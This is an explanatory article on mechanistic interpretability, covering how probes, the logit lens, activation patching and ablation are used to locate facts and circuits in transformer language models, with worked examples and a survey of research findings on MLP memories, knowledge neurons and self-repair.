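# Locating stored information and circuits in transformers, and whether the methods generalise

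## What does it mean to locate something inside a transformer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a neural network's internal parts to try to explain how it turns an input into an output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Much of the research is on transformers, the network design behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude language models. Training adjusts the numbers in such a model, often billions of them, until it predicts text well. Nobody decides in advance which numbers will store the capital of France or handle pronouns, so researchers have to search for them afterwards. When the search succeeds, they usually report that they have "located" a fact, a skill or a concept.

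The word "locate" covers several different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a competent model continues with "German", is enough to distinguish them.

### From the prompt to the prediction

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Merkel" might become "Mer" and "kel"). An embedding table gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage and Nanda's group describe it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

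The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer consists of several parallel attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. The head multiplies the stream x_j at each position j by a matrix to get a "value" vector, v_j = W_V x_j. It then sums the values, weighted by attention scores A_ij, to get r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the stream at the current position i. The scores come from comparing a "query" vector at position i with a "key" vector at each position j. In the Merkel prompt, a head's query at "is" might match the key at "kel", and the head would then copy part of the information in the stream at "kel" to "is".

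An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries are the layer's neurons, then applies a function that suppresses weak or negative entries, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example of how this could produce a fact. In their example, one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and a large weight connects it to an output that stands for "in San Francisco". A similar connection could add "German" to the vector at "kel".

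After the last layer, only the stream at the final token, "is", matters for the next word. An unembedding matrix turns that vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary were just "German", "French" and "Polish", with logits of 6, 3 and 2, "German" would get a probability of about 94 percent.

The matrices are made of weights, which training sets and which stay the same for every prompt. An activation is a vector that the model computes for one prompt at one layer and token position, such as the stream at "kel" after layer 10. Changing the name in the prompt changes the activations.

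### Readable, causal, supplied

Suppose a researcher wants to know where "German" is inside a transformer. One approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a person's language from an activation. If the probe gives the right language for people it did not see in training, the information is readable at that point in the model. Another approach is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from the middle of the model, as if it came from the last layer.

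Information can be readable from an activation without affecting the answer. In the Merkel prompt, "German" may well be readable from the stream at "kel" after the last attention layer, but no attention layer remains to carry anything from "kel" to "is". Overwriting that vector with noise would therefore leave the prediction after "is" exactly the same. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, finds that the probing studies that followed the first large language models often made claims without checking them causally. Some philosophers make use of the information part of the definition of representation. Under the criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, an activation represents something for a task only if the system uses the information to perform that task.

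To claim that an activation is causal is to claim that changing it changes the output. Mueller and colleagues write this as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, z is the activation, z₁ is its normal value, z₂ is the value the researcher replaces it with, and m is some measure of the output. For example, m could be the logit of "German" minus the logit of "French". If m is 3 in the normal run and −1 after the replacement, the indirect effect is 4. The replacement value often comes from a counterfactual prompt, which has the same form but a different correct answer, such as the same sentence about Emmanuel Macron. Swapping activations between runs is called activation patching.

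Causal tests can rule out many candidate locations. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search for "entity cells", neurons tied to one person or thing. The researchers ranked all the MLP neurons in a 28-layer model by how steadily they responded to an entity's name across different prompts, and the top neurons clustered in the first six layers. They then reversed the sign of each candidate's activation and tested the model's recall. For 131 of 200 candidates, recall suffered for that neuron's entity and stayed near normal for others. The other 69 failed this test, although their steady responses had made them look like good locations too.

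An activation can cause a model's answer without being the source of the information. If the sentence "Angela Merkel grew up speaking German" precedes the prompt, a head can copy "German" from that sentence to the last position. The activation it produces may completely determine the answer, even though the word came from the prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses false statements in this way in its test prompts. In one example, a statement that Michel Braudeau's mother tongue is Russian comes before a request to complete a sentence about the language he spoke. A model that answers "Russian" can't have got that from a stored fact about Braudeau.

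The gap also exists without any helpful sentence. In the original prompt, the stream at "is" after the last layer entirely determines the answer, because nothing else reaches the unembedding. Patching it will always have a large effect, so the effect is no evidence of which earlier layers brought in "German". *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that this limit applies to activation patching in general, because finding an important activation does not establish that the module's own parameters implement the capability. Its method intervenes on weights instead, to separate the parameters that carry a capability from the downstream places where its effects meet.

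The strongest claim is that particular weights supply the information. This can be true while the other two are false. The weights that connect Merkel to German still exist when the model is processing a recipe, but no activation will show the connection. Removing them may also make no difference on the Merkel prompt itself, if other weights supply the same answer. A small set of weights does not necessarily have a small effect, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) cautions that a localised change to the weights can act on unrelated properties.

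The three claims do not form a hierarchy with readability at the bottom, because a vector can be causal without being readable. Replacing the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" with those of "Emmanuel Macron" before the first layer should change the answer to "French", so those vectors are causal. But the language may not be readable in them, since no layer has processed them yet. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports something similar deeper in the network for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. These vectors steered the output in cases where the logit lens could not decode them. Another tool might have decoded them, since "not readable" always means not readable by the tools that someone tried.

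### Stored information and circuits

Stored information is knowledge that the weights supply and the prompt does not contain. "German" in the original Merkel prompt meets this definition, but a single correct answer does not show what the model stored. The model might have learned a fact about Merkel, or it might have learned that people with names like hers tend to speak German.

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Input-processing circuits mainly work on what the prompt already contains. The best-known example uses induction heads, which Elhage and Nanda's group found in small transformers without MLP layers. If "Merkel" appeared earlier in a text and "Mer" now appears again, one head has already marked each token with the token before it. An induction head in a later layer uses that mark to find the "kel"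 that followed "Mer" last time, and raises the logit of "kel". The circuit works just as well for a newly invented name. In the Merkel prompt, input processing would include joining the pieces of the name, registering that the answer should be a language, and carrying the result to "is".

Stored information and circuits are both encoded in the weights. An induction circuit, for example, is a procedure learned during training. On a given prompt, stored information supplies part of the answer's content, while a circuit handles content that comes from elsewhere. This difference in function need not match the division between model components, though it is tempting to treat MLP layers as the memory and attention heads as the processor.

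The architecture does not require that division. A head multiplies whatever it copies by W_V and W_O, and those matrices could map a "Merkel" vector onto a "German" one. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that heads do recall some facts this way, although they regard the MLP layers, which hold more than two thirds of a model's parameters, as the main site of recall. MLP layers also process input, for instance when they combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one entity. Even in a transformer with no layers, the embedding and unembedding matrices can together record that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude more generally that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

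### Features and superposition

If neurons and heads are poor units, the usual alternative is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the person speaks German". A feature is usually taken to be a direction in activation space. On this view, an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. The definition of a feature is not settled, however. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting features to properties that humans understand would exclude any that a model had learned but people had not discovered. They settled on a loose definition of features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated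 neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three can share it if they point 120 degrees apart:

- German = (1, 0)
- French = (−0.5, 0.87)
- Polish = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first coordinate responds to all three languages, and neither coordinate is specific to one. We read a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction entry by entry, adding up the products, and replacing the sum with zero if it is negative.

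| Active features | Activation | German reads | French reads | Polish reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| German and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one language active, the reading is perfect, because the overlap with the other two is negative and the last step removes it. Two active languages interfere, and each reads at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the information is lost. The scheme is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, which is plausible for mother tongues. Elhage and Hume's group trained tiny networks of this type, with the output ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Given five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when the data were dense. When each feature was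 absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces have room for far more features. The group thought it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

Because of superposition, a transformer may represent "German" as a direction spread across every neuron in a layer rather than as a single neuron.

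### Two senses of generalising

Generalisation can mean that researchers can run a method on a new model, or that a finding from one model is true of another. Researchers can run patching on almost any transformer whose activations they can access, but the results may not again place Merkel's language in, say, the early MLP layers. A finding may also be true of a commercial model that no outsider can open to check. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), most current work offers interpretations tailored to one fixed task and one model, which leaves the generalisation of findings largely untested.

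Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so whether two models share a finding can't depend on whether head 5 of layer 3 does the same job in both. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways in which components of different models might correspond. They may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. He regards a shared function as the minimum requirement.

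Trott applied two of these, depth and timing, to heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in their random seed. The heads emerged at around the same time in all the runs, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their depth was much less consistent. Even among runs of the smallest model, the strongest such heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his result does not establish that the models' predictions depend on them.

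Trott argues that even if researchers could automatically rerun these methods on every new model, they would still need some account of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of the results. Somebody would also have to check, after each rerun, whether what the method located is readable, causal or supplied by the weights at that spot.

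## How do experiments show which part of a model matters?

Readability is the easiest of the three claims to test, because the researcher only has to look at activations, not change them. To build a linear probe for "speaks German", a researcher collects the activation h at one layer for a few thousand names, labels each name, and fits a vector w and a number b so that w · h + b is positive for German speakers and negative for everyone else.

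A good score on new names can still mislead. A flexible probe may learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and compares the two accuracies. A probe may also detect something correlated with its target, such as nationality instead of mother tongue. Mueller and colleagues raise this problem too, and add that probing studies lack consistent baselines.

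The logit lens needs no training, since the unembedding matrix is already part of the model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it as u(z) = RMSNorm(z)W_U, where z is the activation, W_U is the unembedding matrix and RMSNorm rescales z to a standard size. Applied after every layer, the lens might show "German" becoming the top-ranked token two thirds of the way through the model. But later layers can undo what the lens finds. In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the model's top answer. The lens also misses components that affect the output only through later layers. The first head in an induction circuit may have no direct effect on any logit, yet the circuit fails without it.

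Neither tool intervenes on the model, so neither can show that the model uses what it decodes.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching does intervene. The best-known version is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to search for facts. With invented numbers, it works like this on the Merkel prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and gives "German" a probability of 0.70. The researcher saves every activation.
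2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" before the first layer. The probability of "German" drops to 0.05.
3. In the patched run, the noise stays, but at one layer and token position the researcher overwrites the activation with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual, and the probability rises to 0.45.

Two differences summarise the result:

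Total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65

Indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted = 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40

Restoring this one activation recovers 0.40/0.65, or about 62 percent, of the probability that the noise removed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports its traces as such percentages, which makes facts with different clean probabilities easier to compare. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position and plots the indirect effects as a heat map. The indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. If the same information passes through layer 10 and then layer 11, restoring either layer's activation can recover most of the answer, and restoring both may add almost nothing.

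Real effects are smaller than the ones in my invented example. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly, and drew the noise ten times for each. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.47 percent in the corrupted ones. The noise therefore lowered the probability by about 18.5 percentage points, and an indirect effect of 5 points recovers more than a quarter of that loss.

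### Restoring a part or breaking it

The previous section measured the indirect effect in the opposite direction, by starting from a normal run and corrupting one activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this "noising" and the restoring version "denoising". Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the answer back, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. The two methods can give different results for the same circuit.

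Their example is an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the answer, so corruption finds the whole circuit. Restoring one component's value from the clean run, in a run on two random words, finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output fails because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" fails because "Nobel" is missing. Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already reflects what the head and the embeddings did.

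### Choosing the corruption

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two runs. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several alternative prompts to patch from. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that track the language. A component that only represents that the answer is a place would behave the same way in the Colosseum and Louvre runs, so patching between them would miss it, however important it was.

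Noise gives much less control over what changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with counterfactual prompts on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring MLP layers at the last token of the subject peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with counterfactual prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, counterfactual prompts gave the sharper result.

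Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. They tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes these with "Mary", using "name mover" heads that copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When a counterfactual prompt swapped the names' roles, the heads correctly switched to the other name. When noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that direct the name movers' attention. This recovered the model's full preference for the right name under the counterfactual prompt, but only about half of it under noise. They call the evidence tentative, but I think it is enough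 reason to prefer counterfactual prompts where they exist.

Patching copies activations from one prompt to another position by position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. Such pairs don't always exist. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied how models cope with damaged inputs and could not patch the prompts with missing or extra words. Corrupting the prompt with noise avoids this problem, but the noise level needs tuning. Meng and colleagues set it at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and found that much weaker noise barely disturbed the answer, which left almost nothing for patching to restore.

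The results also depend on how the experimenter measures the model's output. Suppose that only two answers compete and a component adds 2 to the right answer's logit. If that answer's probability was 0.1 percent, it rises to about 0.7 percent, but if it was 27 percent, the same addition raises it to 73 percent. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 3 percent, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and with this measure they missed a head that they found with others. They recommend measuring the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, but warn that a patch can raise this difference just by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

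### One layer or a window of layers

When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP layer, the effect was generally negligible, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time and plotted each result at the middle of its window. Their maps of MLP layers in the next section come from these windows. The 2026 work on diffusion models also restored windows of layers, for the same reason. A bright spot at layer 17 on such a map means that a group of layers around 17 had a joint effect, though layer 17 may have had little effect by itself.

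A window can also make the effect look larger than the sum of its layers' separate effects. Suppose that in the corrupted run "German" trails its only rival by 3 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.05, and that restoring each of five layers adds 1 logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 0.12, a gain of 0.07, and five such gains sum to about 0.36. But restoring all five layers together puts "German" ahead by 2 logits and raises its probability to 0.88, a gain of 0.83, even though each layer still contributes only 1 logit.

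Zhang and Nanda made this comparison in GPT-2 XL. In the original noise-and-probability setting, windows of three, five and ten layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effects of single layers. Windows typically gave at least 20 percent more than that sum with other measures too, so the curve of the softmax can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window also stops corrupted information from flowing between its layers, or that several layers together perform a step that none can perform alone. They advise trying single layers first.

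### When removing a part changes nothing

A more basic weakness of testing one part at a time is that it can miss parts that substitute for each other. Suppose a model's output is max(A, B), where A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. If we remove either part, the other still supplies the 1, so each test suggests that the part is irrelevant, even though removing both changes the output to 0. The table compares this with min(A, B), which needs both parts, as the Nobel circuit does.

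| Experiment | Output of max(A, B) | Output of min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A only | 1 | 0 |
| Remove B only | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A only | 1 | 0 |
| Restore B only | 1 | 0 |

Restoring finds both parts of the max model and corrupting finds neither, while the min model gives the opposite result. Running both kinds of test would therefore find the parts in both models, at least when the models are this simple. Researchers could also test pairs, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three.

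Trained models contain something like the max circuit. When researchers removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, "backup" heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in the Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the answer's logit. They also measured its total effect, which is how far the logit falls when they replace that output with one from another prompt and let later layers react. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm whatever depends on it. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Around the middle of the network,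 later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost logit.

This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot have caused the effect here. Dropout was an early guess because it switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary training text:

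Self-repair = (change in the answer's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. Researchers found it in models of several families and sizes, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a useful head even improved the prediction.

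"Repair" is a misleading word for some of this. One cause is the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. Another cause is erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposition is a standing feature of the intact model, which would mean that the offset doesn't require a mechanism that detects the damage and compensates for it.

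Some components do seem to compensate for removed ones, however. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of compensation. Of this, 0.51 came from a net change in the contributions of other heads and MLP layers, excluding a set of heads known to suppress copying. The MambaVision study, which used a vision model that is only partly a transformer, found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, and that a disturbance of the same size was not enough to trigger it.

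Researchers can look for backups by removing the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, which has three main name movers and eight documented backups. When it ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. When it ranked them by how much their importance grew after the three name movers were removed, the figure was 94 percent. This approach requires the researcher to know the main components already.

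Newer models have redundant layers as well as redundant heads. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as the one about Merkel's mother tongue. They passed her name through a few chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the skipped layers. For most facts, they found at least one other set of layers that sufficed, deeper and longer than the set the model normally relied on.

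Ablation is still useful. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so some signal remains, and Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after a large reduction. Ablation may miss borderline components, though. A large effect is therefore fair evidence that a component matters on the tested prompts, but a small effect is poor evidence that it doesn't.

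### Patching a single direction

Researchers can make the opposite error, finding a large effect in the wrong place, when they patch only part of an activation. If features are directions, it makes sense to swap the component along one direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which the swap changes the answer through a normally dormant pathway.

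Suppose a model's activation is (a, b, c) and its output is 2b + c, where a positive output means "German" and a negative one means "French". The German prompt gives (1, 0, 1) and the French prompt gives (−1, 0, −1), so the outputs are 1 and −1. The entry a records the language but doesn't affect the output. The entry b has a strong connection to the output but is zero on every prompt, so only c determines the result.

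Suppose a researcher now patches the direction that combines a and b equally. This replaces the average of a and b with its value from the French prompt and preserves the difference between them. In the German run the average goes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the activation becomes (0, −1, 1). The output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as in the French run. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the language, although c never changed and b took a value that no prompt produces. The mistake shows up if the researcher patches the entries one at a time, because only c has an effect. The mistake is harder to spot when an optimiser has searched a space of thousands of dimensions for the direction that changes the answer most.

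In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most people would consider correct can also meet it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. The toy case is clear only because we stipulated that b is always zero. In a real model, a researcher who finds that a pathway is inactive on a few hundred test prompts still has to check whether it is active on others.

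## Where are facts stored?

The weights that link Merkel to German could be in any of the model's matrices. Researchers have mostly searched the MLP layers, partly because these layers hold many of the parameters and partly because their structure resembles a lookup table.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP layer, leaving out its bias terms, as

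FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector at one token position, K and V are the layer's two weight matrices, and f is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron i owns one row of K, its key k_i, and one row of V, its value v_i. (These have nothing to do with the keys and values in attention.) The layer's output is then a weighted sum of values:

FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

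Suppose the vector at "kel" scores 2 against one neuron's key, −1 against a second and 0.5 against a third. ReLU sets the negative score to 0, so the layer adds 2v₁ + 0.5v₃ to the stream. If v₁ raises the logit of "German" by 1.5 and v₃ lowers it by 1, the layer's contribution to that logit is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

Geva and Schuster's group sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model to find out what their keys respond to. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these examples and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, topics such as television shows were more common. The group also turned each value into a ranking of next words, much as the logit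 lens does. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's strongest example for up to 3.5 percent of neurons, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance.

Few of these patterns are facts, and the model rarely relies on a single entry. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in it. Later work nevertheless kept the formula, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes retrieving knowledge as one interpretation of what an MLP layer does.

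### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a stronger claim, that a handful of neurons express a particular fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each neuron by

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. The formula raises the activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on P. The exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is the probability lost by setting that one neuron to zero. (Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.) A neuron with a good backup will therefore get a low score, as it would in any test that removes one part at a time.

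For each fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most rewordings of the prompt. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, but that number is less striking because the paper adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. Doubling the activations of a fact's neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 31 percent on average. Setting them to zero lowered it by 29 percent, so most of the probability remained.

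Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar instead of facts. They found one BERT neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that", in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Suppressing these neurons shifted probabilities but changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices on the grammar tests. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which more often precedes a plural noun than a singular one. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

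Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". A pattern in the weights that makes "German" likely after "Merkel" is stored information in the sense used here, even if it only reflects how often the words occur together. But the grammar result shows that the search isn't specific to facts and can select neurons that don't determine the answer.

### From the subject to the answer

Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the blank, where the model predicts the answer. This may be one reason the neurons they found were mostly in the top layers. Meng and colleagues traced every token position in GPT-2 XL and found an important site much earlier in the network.

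The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by roughly 18.5 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring it in the last layers at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect, as patching there always does. At the last subject token, restoring a window of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

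To test whether the MLP layers were responsible for this effect, Meng and colleagues again restored the stream at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not cause this change. Information about the clean name apparently has to pass through the middle MLP layers before the model can produce the answer.

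Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a subject and outputs memorised properties of it, that these outputs accumulate, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, and tested this by editing weights.

Their map is an average across facts, and some facts depart from it. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name. Niu and colleagues report that many individual facts show no clear division between an early and a late site. The type of corruption also matters. The MLP peak nearly vanished when Zhang and Nanda replaced noise with counterfactual prompts. The evidence that facts are stored in middle MLP layers is therefore weaker than the averaged map suggests.

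Later work filled in the steps between the subject and the answer. On the Merkel prompt, the usual account has three stages:

1. Early attention layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token, "kel".
2. MLP layers at "kel" add attributes of Merkel to the stream, perhaps including "German", "Berlin" and "chancellor".
3. Later attention heads at "is", which by then have information about the relation "mother tongue", extract the attribute that the prompt asks for.

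Hochman and colleagues credit the first stage to a 2023 study by Nanda and others. Much of the evidence for the other two comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the damage occurring in earlier layers. The relation thus reaches the last token in earlier layers than the subject does, even in prompts that mention the subject first.

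To look for the added attributes, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the 50 top-ranked words. They then measured what share of these words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share was close to 50 percent in the later layers, compared with 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J for the average of the name's embeddings before any layer had processed them. By setting the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that token, they traced the increase mainly to the early MLP layers.

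This measure counts related words, whether or not they are true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure also shows only that the attributes can be read at the subject, not that the model uses them to answer. The blocking experiment adds causal evidence by showing that the answer depends on information passed from the subject.

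Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70 percent of predictions. Many of these heads had mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights, so some of the stored information may enter at the third stage rather than the second. The balance between attention and MLP layers may also vary between model designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds recall more concentrated in attention than in MLP layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

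### Neurons that identify an entity

The three-stage account does not explain how the model gets from a gathered name to a set of attributes. A single neuron may respond to the person and trigger the rest of the process. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in the brain a grandmother cell, a neuron that would respond only to one's grandmother. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* searched for such "entity cells" among the MLP neurons of seven models, using 200 well-known people, places and works.

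The researchers gave each model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation against the neuron's mean and spread on 399 generic prompts, to get a value z. They then ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32. If its standard deviation were 4, it would score 16, the same as a neuron with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The score therefore rewards neurons that respond both strongly and consistently, whatever the prompt asks about the entity.

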